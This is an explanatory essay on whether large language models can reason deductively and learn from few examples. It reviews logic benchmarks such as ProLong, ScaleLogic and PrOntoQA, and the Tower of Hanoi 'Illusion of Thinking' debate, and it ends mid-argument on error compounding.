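# The limits of large language models in deductive reasoning and in learning new skills from few examples

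## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models, and people use them to write software, work through mathematics and answer questions about documents. Critics complain that the models don't reliably draw the conclusions that follow from given premises, and that they need far more data than a person does to learn something new. Each complaint has a mild version and a drastic one, and people easily switch between the two when they argue.

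### How a model learns and how it answers

The network receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it predicts the next token from the preceding ones. Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026) describes pre-training as a process in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a large text collection, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, so that it follows instructions.

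In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed. The model adds a token to the user's prompt, then predicts the next token from the extended text. It can still use examples or instructions in the prompt to do a new task, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, researchers gave the model a definition of an invented verb, "screeg". Without any change to its weights, the model wrote a sentence containing "screeghed at each other", which has a plausible past tense but slightly misuses the verb.

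A model may also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each new token joins the text from which the model predicts, so the model can use the result of one step in the next. Türkoğlu cites an early case from 2022, in which researchers put worked solutions into the prompt of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. On problems that needed only one step, accuracy rose slightly or fell.

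Developers now train models to write such chains without worked examples in the prompt, by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. It works best where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sets out one procedure. For each question the model writes 16 responses. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and assigns a reward *r*. Each response then gets a score relative to its group:

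*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. (The actual reward also has a part for correct formatting.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes responses like the right ones more likely and responses like the wrong ones less likely. Over the whole run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition paper, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew longer as it improved. A reasoning model is one that has learned, mostly in this way, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

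Two consequences of the formula are relevant to the complaints. First, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a sound one. Second, if all 16 responses fail in the same way, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to training, so the model must already be able to reach the right answer occasionally.

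### Deduction, and what it is not

Deduction is drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Take four premises. Mira is a nurse at the clinic. Every nurse at the clinic has a badge. Everyone with a badge can open the store room. Everyone who can open the store room must sign the register. Then:

1. Mira has a badge.
2. Mira can open the store room.
3. Mira must sign the register.

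Proof depth is the number of inference steps on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion, here three. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, gives a definition of deductive reasoning that fits a model's chain of thought. Each step, *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, must follow from the premises **x** and the steps before it, and the answer *y* must follow from the premises and all the steps. A statement follows from others if it is true in every situation where they are all true. A model that guesses the right answer, or reaches it through a step that does not follow, does not meet this definition, but a test that marks only answers will still count its answer as correct.

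An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion, as in this example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*: all toasters are made of gold; all things made of gold are time-travel devices; therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The premises are false too, but the argument is valid. An invalid argument can also have true premises and a true conclusion: all popes live at the Vatican; John Paul II lived at the Vatican; therefore John Paul II was a pope. This is invalid because someone who isn't a pope, such as a gardener, could live there too. A model with a good memory for facts might wrongly accept the second argument and reject the first. Since validity depends on form, a tester can replace popes and toasters with invented words without changing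 the correct answer.

The other two main types of inference carry no such guarantee. Induction draws a likely conclusion from observed frequencies. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is one of them, she probably speaks both. Abduction infers the best explanation of the facts. If two men who ended their friendship in a terrible row are out jogging together, they have presumably made up. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), which adds that further information can undo an abductive conclusion, such as learning that the joggers are former business partners with money to discuss. No extra premise can undo a valid deduction. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), which takes the threefold division from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, treats deduction as deterministic and the other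 two as probabilistic.

Working out a rule from a few examples is induction rather than deduction. The two complaints about language models therefore concern different abilities, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

### Two kinds of sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. For language models, the term has two meanings. Training sample efficiency is how little data a system needs in training to reach a given level of ability. Task sample efficiency is how few examples or actions a trained system needs to master one new task.

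The GPT-3 paper (2020) distinguished the efficiency of pre-training from the efficiency of learning from the prompt. It claimed some progress towards human efficiency in learning from the prompt, but conceded that GPT-3 had seen much more text in pre-training than a person sees in a lifetime. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*. They describe pre-training as many orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and learning from the prompt as much more efficient than pre-training but still well short of human learning.

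In public arguments, people often use evidence about how efficiently a model learns during training to judge how quickly the trained model can learn a new task, or the reverse. A model trained on trillions of tokens may still learn an unfamiliar puzzle from three examples, but this is not evidence of how efficiently it learned during training.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates this separation. They trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters that periodically make extra passes over the text in their context, and measured how much context such a model needs to predict unseen computer code as well as an ordinary model does with about 16,000 tokens. It needed 2.10 times less context with two passes in total and 2.39 times less with four, which is a gain in task sample efficiency. But the same models did worse than the ordinary one at the very start of a text, where a prediction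 depends mostly on what is already stored in the weights.

Models are hard to compare with people because people's learning isn't divided into training and prompting. Someone who learns to drive keeps the skill, but a model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. To make a skill permanent, developers have to train the weights again, and the resources this takes count as part of training. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that even after pre-training, this takes at least hundreds of human experts writing examples and marking schemes for each skill. If that is right, it is a reply to people who excuse the resources used in pre-training as a substitute for human evolution, because an educated adult does not need hundreds of teachers to learn another skill.

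### Four things called scaling

Whether these limits will go away by themselves is usually put as a question about scaling. The word covers at least four things.

Scaling originally meant pre-training with more parameters, data and computation. More parameters do not always produce a better model. Türkoğlu describes a comparison of two models with the same computing budget, in which Chinchilla, four times smaller than Gopher but trained on more text, scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on a broad test of knowledge. Size also matters for learning from few examples, because the predictions of larger models improve faster as the prompt gets longer, as Lee and colleagues report from earlier work. But larger models need more hardware every time they are used. Kimi K3, a recent model with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit into the memory of a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips unless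 its operators compress the weights.

Developers can also do more reinforcement learning, which adds both computation and training data. The model produces many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model is trained on those.

A third way is to use more computation for each answer, through longer chains of thought or repeated attempts. This does not require changing the model's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the mathematics examination with single answers, and 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one.

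Finally, a model's harness is the software around it that controls its input, memory and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this "scaffolding". Giving a model a tool can change what a test measures. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests models on logic problems written in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. An ordinary Prolog interpreter, which involves no machine learning, solves the largest of these problems in half a second. A model with access to an interpreter would only have to pass the program along. The system as a whole would deduce the right answer, but the test would not show whether the model could do so by itself.

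Authors disagree about which of these belong to "scaling alone". In 2020 the GPT-3 paper predicted that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits and would have to be combined with a different approach. One approach it suggested was reinforcement learning, which many people now count as scaling. A sceptic of scaling in 2020 and an enthusiast in 2026 can therefore both take the same history as evidence for their view.

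### Strong and weak forms

Each claimed limit has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that large language models cannot, in principle, reason deductively or learn new skills from few examples. The weak version is that they can, but do so unreliably or inefficiently. Training data has a separate row for the reasons given above.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A language model cannot deduce. It produces text that resembles deduction. | It deduces correctly on many problems, but fails too often as proofs get longer or the wording changes. |
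| Learning a new task | Examples in a prompt only help it recognise tasks that its training covered. | It can acquire a new skill, but needs more examples, actions or computation than a person. |
| Training data | No enlargement of present models will bring their needs near a person's. | Present models use vastly more data than a person to reach comparable ability. |

A bad score cannot establish a strong form of the claim, because it comes from one model, on one date, with one prompt and one output limit, and the next model may pass. Showing that models "cannot" do something requires an argument, with its assumptions stated, that the network or its training leads to the failure at any size. A good score can be stronger evidence against such a claim than a bad score is for it. A single success is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot deduce at all if the problem was new, the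 steps were sound, and the solution was too long to reach by luck.

"In principle" needs care, though, because any finite reasoner, including a person with a pencil, fails at some length of proof. A fairer question is whether the model has learned a procedure that keeps working at greater depths until the model runs out of room. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested roughly this in eight reasoning models. All were nearly perfect on short proofs, and most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. The researchers infer that the models lack a "robust, generalizable implementation" of the procedure. This is good evidence for the weak form. It is also some evidence of what present models have failed to learn, but it does not show that no such network could learn it.

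Some strong claims do not rest on test scores. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that models generate text from learned associations and appear to reason abductively only because their training texts record human reasoning. This argument does not carry over to deduction as defined earlier, because a chain of steps is deductive if each step follows, whatever produced it. A definition that also requires understanding is stricter, and no test result can settle whether a model meets it.

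A failure called "fundamental" is not always permanent. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish three kinds of failure: fundamental failures, which are intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many tasks; limitations in particular fields; and answers that change with small variations in the question. Yet they trace several fundamental failures partly to training data and methods, and they list remedies.

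Judging the weak forms of a claim requires success rates measured on many problems of controlled difficulty, over repeated runs. It also requires the cost of each answer and, if the claim mentions people, results from people working under the same conditions. A single failure or success proves little about these forms.

Showing that a model has learned a new task also requires showing that the task was new to it. The GPT-3 paper left open whether the examples in its prompts taught the model a task or helped it recognize one from training. It placed the possibilities on a spectrum, from test items that closely match the training data to a skill learned from scratch, and added that it is unclear what people learn from scratch either. Hidden test sets help, and ARC-AGI, a collection of grid puzzles, relies on them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) connects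 ARC-AGI to François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. But a hidden puzzle can still resemble a public one, so a task's novelty is a matter of degree.

The strong form of the claim about training data depends on extending fitted curves to sizes that nobody has built, and it covers only models that stay on those curves. The weak form has much better support, and the remaining disagreement is about how much it matters. The Dwarkesh Podcast argues for the strong form but also gives the best reason to think the weak one matters little, which is that a company can train a model once, at a cost that is absurd by human standards, and spread that cost over billions of sessions. How well this argument holds depends on how much of a job consists of problems that nobody could have trained the model for in advance.

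## Testing deduction with problems whose proofs are known

A computer program can generate any number of logic problems. If it builds each problem around a proof, testers know the right answer and the number of proof steps from the start, so they can check whether models fail more often as proofs get longer.

The early tests of this kind used proofs of at most five steps. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built RuleTaker from short English facts and rules such as "Big people are rough", and trained the language model RoBERTa to judge statements true or false. A version trained on proofs of up to three steps got 97.6% of five-step problems right, but a version trained on proofs of up to two steps got only 37.2%. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a model to write out the proof as well. On five-step problems,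 99.3% of its answers and 86.4% of its proofs were correct. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, tested models with no special training, giving them eight worked examples in the prompt. Their test, PrOntoQA, has proofs of one, three and five steps, mostly about invented creatures such as a "wumpus". OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the only model to beat chance, did well on proofs of up to three steps, but fell to chance on five-step proofs when the sentences came in the opposite order to the proof.

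### Building the problems

The builder first chooses a fragment of logic, meaning which kinds of statement can occur and which inferences they allow. PrOntoQA needs only one kind of step, from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore". *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleLogic, a test with five fragments. The simplest contains only "if–then", and the other four add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn. ProLong, the Prolog test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, allows "if–then" and "and", but no negation and no rules that refer back to themselves. Each predicate (the name of a property or relation) has only one rule, so a solver never has to choose between rules or back out of a dead end.

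The builder must also decide how to treat a statement that has no proof. RuleTaker counts it as false. ProofWriter has a version in which the right answer is "unknown". In ProLong, the question is only whether the statement is provable.

ProLong's generator next creates the rules and facts. RuleTaker's generator drew them at random and then worked out everything that followed, but ProLong's works backwards from a target statement, which makes it easier to get a deep proof. It writes a rule that would establish the target, makes each condition of that rule a new target, and repeats this until it turns the remaining targets into facts. One branch has to reach the chosen depth, while the others get random shorter depths. The generator then shuffles all the lines.

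Al-Negheimish and colleagues give an example with four rules. The same rules could also express an office's policy on access to its computer systems. In Prolog, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any object.

- `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)`: employee X may use system Y if someone has approved Y for X and X has done the security training.
- `q(X,Y) :- r(X), t(Y)`: someone has approved system X for employee Y if X is on the authorised list and someone has verified Y.
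- `t(X) :- u(X)`: someone has verified X if X has passed a background check.
- `u(X) :- v(X)`: X has passed a background check if X has proved their identity.

The test itself uses only the bare letters, so that no model can draw on what it has read about offices. Suppose the facts are r(o2), s(o1) and v(o1), and the query is p(o1,o2). Working backwards by hand:

1. p(o1,o2) needs q(o2,o1) and s(o1). The two objects have swapped places in q. s(o1) is a fact.
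2. q(o2,o1) needs r(o2) and t(o1). r(o2) is a fact.
3. t(o1) needs u(o1).
4. u(o1) needs v(o1), which is a fact.

Every branch ends in a fact, so the query is provable, and the longest branch uses four rules, so its depth is four.

To make the unprovable twin, the generator copies the facts for a new pair of objects, which gives r(o4), s(o3) and v(o3), and then changes one of them, for example v(o3) to v(o4). All six facts go into the same program, and the second query is p(o3,o4). Its attempted proof follows the same four steps but fails at the end because v(o3) is missing. The twins share every rule and fact, so a model can't use differences between programs to tell which query is provable. A model that only checks whether there is some fact about v will wrongly accept the second query, because it ignores which object the fact is about.

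ScaleLogic uses the same idea in a multiple-choice format. Each problem usually has four candidate conclusions, each with its own proof, and the generator damages one randomly chosen premise in each of three proofs. The model has to find the conclusion that still follows, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

A solver then confirms the labels. ProLong used SWI-Prolog, an ordinary interpreter. But a correct label doesn't guarantee that a problem is as deep as its builder intended, because the problem may have a shorter proof than the one the generator planted. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) identified the steps that no proof can avoid. ProofWriter's five-step problems have 4.74 such steps on average. In FLD×2, another collection, problems labelled as five steps deep have only about two. One common shortcut is to combine "a implies b" and "b implies c" into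 "a implies c", which skips the step that establishes b. The number of unavoidable steps depends on the inference rules the tester allows, and allowing more rules can lower it but never raise it. ProLong has only one rule per predicate, which prevents competing routes to a conclusion, though a solver can still merge neighbouring rules.

The mix of right answers also has to be the same at every depth, because otherwise a model could do well by using the apparent depth as a clue. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that without balancing, the share of problems whose answer is "unknown" falls from 69% at depth 0 to 3% at depth 5. ProLong avoids this problem by giving every provable query an unprovable twin at the same depth. Unprovable statements have no proof whose depth can be measured, so *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive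 Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) instead counts the rounds of inference until nothing new follows.

A short script can extract the final answer and compare it with the label. To check the reasoning too, Saparov and He translated each sentence of the chain of thought back into logic and checked whether it followed from earlier sentences, whether it skipped a step, and whether it led towards the conclusion. On five-step problems about invented creatures, 93.2% of text-davinci-002's steps were valid by the strictest standard, but the model was bad at choosing which valid step to take. In its failed proofs, the first mistake was most often a valid step that did not lead towards the conclusion.

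### What ProLong found

ProLong appeared in October 2026. It has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22 and two queries per program, for a total of 2,400 items. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, all released between February and April 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models. The models had no tools and could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, or 82,000 for the Qwen models.

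The problems grow much faster than their depth, because most rules have more than one condition and each condition may need a rule of its own. The median program has 9 rules at depth 4, 95 at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22, where it is 62,000 tokens long. A proof at depth 22 is a large tree with thousands of branches, and 22 is the length of the longest branch. The researchers nevertheless describe the proofs as simple chains, because the solver never has to choose between rules.

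DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models averaged 99% at depth 0 and 70% at depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was close to chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 scored high until depth 16, then declined to 67% at depth 20.

With 200 questions per depth, luck alone can move a score by several points. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* independent questions is

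√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For *p* = 0.67 and *n* = 200, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 74%. GPT-5.5 clearly did better than guessing at depth 20. If a model guesses, the standard error is 3.5 points and it will usually score between 43% and 57%, so a score of 55% is no evidence of deduction.

ProLong's questions aren't fully independent, because each pair shares a program. The true error is larger than the formula gives if some programs are harder than others for both queries. It is smaller if a model answers "unprovable" to everything, because it then gets exactly one query of each pair right and always scores 50%.

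Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whatever the query, and by depths 16 to 18 this made up the great majority of their answers. GPT-5.5 showed the same trend, but more weakly. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones. It therefore got at most 94 of 200 answers right, or 47%, a score that could be mistaken for random guessing. The Qwen3.5 models failed mainly because they ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, even at depth 10, where the median program has only 2,500 tokens.

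A model with this habit will get many unprovable queries right without identifying why they fail. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of them, but only 34 of those answers named the missing fact. Another 21 named a fact that the program does prove, 15 gave a vague and incomplete argument, and 14 gave no reasoning. Of the 70 answers that gave reasoning, just under half named the right fact.

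These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the answers. OpenAI also releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's chain of thought, so some of the vague answers may have had better reasoning behind them. This is a weaker excuse for the 21 answers that gave a wrong reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's chain of thought can be read in full, and it named the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct rejections.

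Al-Negheimish and colleagues say that a larger output allowance might raise the scores, especially on deep problems. Four of the models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, so the cap probably didn't stop them. But 20,000 tokens are far too few to write out a proof that uses every rule of a 62,000-token program, and a model that tried to write out every step at depth 22 would probably have hit the cap. The scores at the greatest depths therefore show how models perform when they can't write out every step. The scores around depth 10 are a better test of whether they have learned the procedure at all.

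The results also cover only one narrow kind of problem, without negation or recursion, and the eight models tested are no longer the newest. They do not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026 and which seems to have no published ProLong score.

### Separating depth from length

Deeper ProLong problems are also longer, so a model might fail on them because it loses track of a long text. The main results can't separate the effects of depth and length because the two are so highly correlated (0.97). A first statistical analysis attributed nearly all of the decline to length, but with such a high correlation, a small amount of noise can change how much of the decline is attributed to each.

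The researchers therefore generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different depths of the same program. In the four-rule example above, they would ask about t(o1), which is two steps from the facts, as well as p(o1,o2). Each program had one provable and one unprovable query at each of six depths, for a total of 600 queries. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

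| Depth of query | Original programs: accuracy | Original programs: median tokens | Shared programs: accuracy | Shared programs: median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

Answering a query at depth 0 only requires checking whether a certain fact is in the program. The models got 99.1% of these right when the program consisted of about two facts, and 85.5% when they had to find the fact in a text of 2,600 tokens. This drop of about 14 points can't come from depth, which is the same in both cases. Accuracy also falls by 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10 in the shared programs, where the length stays the same and so can't be the cause.

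In a statistical model fitted to the new data, both factors have a clear effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of length multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.58, and the same increase in depth multiplies them by about 0.70.

"Length" and "depth" each cover more than one source of difficulty. For a shallow query in a shared program, most of the text is irrelevant, so the effect of length includes the difficulty of finding the relevant lines. A deeper query needs more rules as well as a longer path, and the experiment doesn't separate those two. The experiment did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so it is unclear whether length and depth contribute equally to their decline at greater depths.

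### Tests with other problems and models

Juran and colleagues ran a test in English with a more favourable result. They wrote 600 problems, with between 1 and 20 steps that any proof would have to include, and asked whether a statement followed from the premises, contradicted them, or did neither. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at a low reasoning effort, made no mistakes on the problems that had a proof. Google's Gemma-4-31B got 95% right on those with 13 or more steps. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 89% on problems with one to three steps to 10% on the longest, where a high reasoning effort raised its score only to 13%.

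In almost all of its mistakes, gpt-oss-120b answered "neither" and reported that a premise was missing, which is the kind of error that Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe. In every error that the researchers traced by hand, the premise was in the text.

One DeepSeek model gets every 20-step proof right in Juran and colleagues' test, while another fails almost every provable query at depth 22 in ProLong. These results don't really conflict, because the first test counts all the necessary steps, while ProLong's depth counts only the longest path. A 20-step proof is about as large as a ProLong proof at depth 6, where the median program has 23 rules and the four open models averaged 89.5%. The size of the whole proof may therefore be a better guide to difficulty than its depth.

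Wang and colleagues gave ScaleLogic to six models at depths from 4 to 32, using the fragment that includes "for all". GPT-4o scored close to chance by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The four reasoning models kept their scores up to greater depths, but they also declined markedly beyond depth 12. Each depth had only 30 problems, so the scores are imprecise. At a score of 40%, the 95% interval is about 18 points on either side, which includes the 25% expected from guessing.

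In their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on depth-8 problems from the same fragment. Its accuracy on new problems of that kind rose from 34% to 90%. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the researchers checked the reasoning separately. Using a theorem prover, they found that 94.6% of the statements in the model's correct answers followed from the premises. In 89.4% of the correct answers, the statements before the conclusion were enough to prove it.

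This is good evidence that a low score on deep problems can reflect a lack of training, at least for a small model and problems that all come from one generator. However, the number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for the simplest fragment, which has only "if–then", and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as much training in the simplest fragment and six times as much in the richest.

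### Chains of equalities

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) uses even simpler logic. Its problems contain only statements that two variables are equivalent, and the model has to say whether two given variables are equivalent. For example, *a* = *c* follows from *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*. The generator takes *n* variables and links each pair with a fixed probability. Depth is the smallest number of links that connect the two variables in the question.

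With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 without a reasoning mode answered about 4% of questions wrong at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered about 0.04% wrong at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. Its error rate roughly doubled with each additional step, which is faster than it would grow if the chance of error per step were constant. But 0.04% is four errors in 10,000 questions, so the measured growth at shallow depths depends on very few mistakes.

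DeepSeek-V3.2's 85% error rate is well above the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so Zheng and colleagues are wrong to describe it as close to random. Two variables have a depth only if a chain connects them, so the correct answer at every depth is "yes". The model therefore answered "no" to most of these questions. This looks like the same tendency to answer "no" that appears in ProLong, here after only two or three steps.

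It may also explain why DeepSeek-V3.2's errors peaked near the point where there are just enough links to join all the variables into one group. The researchers attributed this peak to the disorder of the problem at that point. But once nearly all variables belong to one group, the right answer is nearly always "yes", so a model that answers "no" unless it sees a direct link will be wrong most of the time. DeepSeek-R1's errors peaked with fewer links, where the connecting chains are longest, so depth seems to be the main source of difficulty for this model.

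Changes to the prompt made little difference to DeepSeek-V3.2. It did no better when the prompt stated the rules of equivalence, and examples of the required inference helped at most slightly. It did better when the prompt described the same task as finding connected points in a graph. Turning on its reasoning mode made the largest difference. At the most difficult setting with 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on more than 90% of the questions without reasoning and on about 1% with it. GPT-5-mini, another reasoning model, was also wrong on about 1%.

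On larger problems, with 200 variables, DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose above 10% at the hardest settings, even when each prompt contained only one question.

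## Ruling out faults in the test

A falling score counts against a model only if the model could have scored well on the test. In June 2025 a group at Apple reported that several leading models failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. A critic replied the same month that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed longer answers than the models could write. The group revised its paper in November, and other researchers have repeated parts of the work, so it is now fairly clear which results were caused by faults in the test.

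### The four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles that can grow without any change in their rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: *n* disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The solver moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: *n* red and *n* blue checkers stand in a row with one empty square between the colours. They swap sides by sliding forward into the empty square or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
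- River Crossing: *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern and may only move the top block of a stack.

These are planning puzzles rather than strict tests of deduction, because the solver chooses among legal moves. But whether a move is legal follows from the rules and the current position, and the solver must get this right at every move of a long solution.

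The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator played out the moves. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move meant failure.

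On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds scored zero, even when the ordinary models were given enough extra attempts to use as many tokens as the reasoning models. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but shorter ones near the point of collapse, although most were well below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, the models still collapsed at about the same size.

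### Answers too long to write

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that these failures came mostly from the design of the experiment. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, which began as a joke, but *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) treats some of its objections as legitimate. One of them concerns the length of the solutions. The third column of this table uses Lawsen's estimate that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write. The last two columns show how often a model would complete the whole solution without a mistake if it got each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

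| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No mistakes at 99% per move | No mistakes at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A solution for 10 disks fits easily within the 64,000-token limit. A solution for 15 disks needs about five times that many tokens, so no model could have passed, however well it reasoned. The revised paper drops all sizes above 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt required the models to write the full list of moves in both their reasoning and their answer, and two copies would take about 82,000 tokens.

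But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. In the revised comment, Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. If the models had only cut their answers short, the moves they did list would have been correct.

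Two replications of the Tower of Hanoi test suggest that limits on answer length do not explain the models' failures. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still fell to nearly zero even though no answer reached the limit, but they ran each test only once. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous answer had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It no longer had to write a long answer, but solving eight disks still required 255 correct moves in a row.

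Su and colleagues also had the ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once, because they kept going in loops. Keeping track of the disks was therefore not the only obstacle.

The drop in reasoning effort also appeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues warn against measuring effort by total tokens, because an attempt that ends at an early mistake uses few tokens whatever the reason for the mistake. But tokens per request also fell once the puzzle was beyond the model's ability, and each request was only for a few moves, so the length of the answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The drop does depend on the set-up, because two copies of the model working on the puzzle in a dialogue kept writing at length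 without reaching the goal.

### What a sudden drop shows

If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the *n*-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake with probability *p*^(2ⁿ − 1). Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate per move makes the score fall steeply as disks are added, as the table shows.

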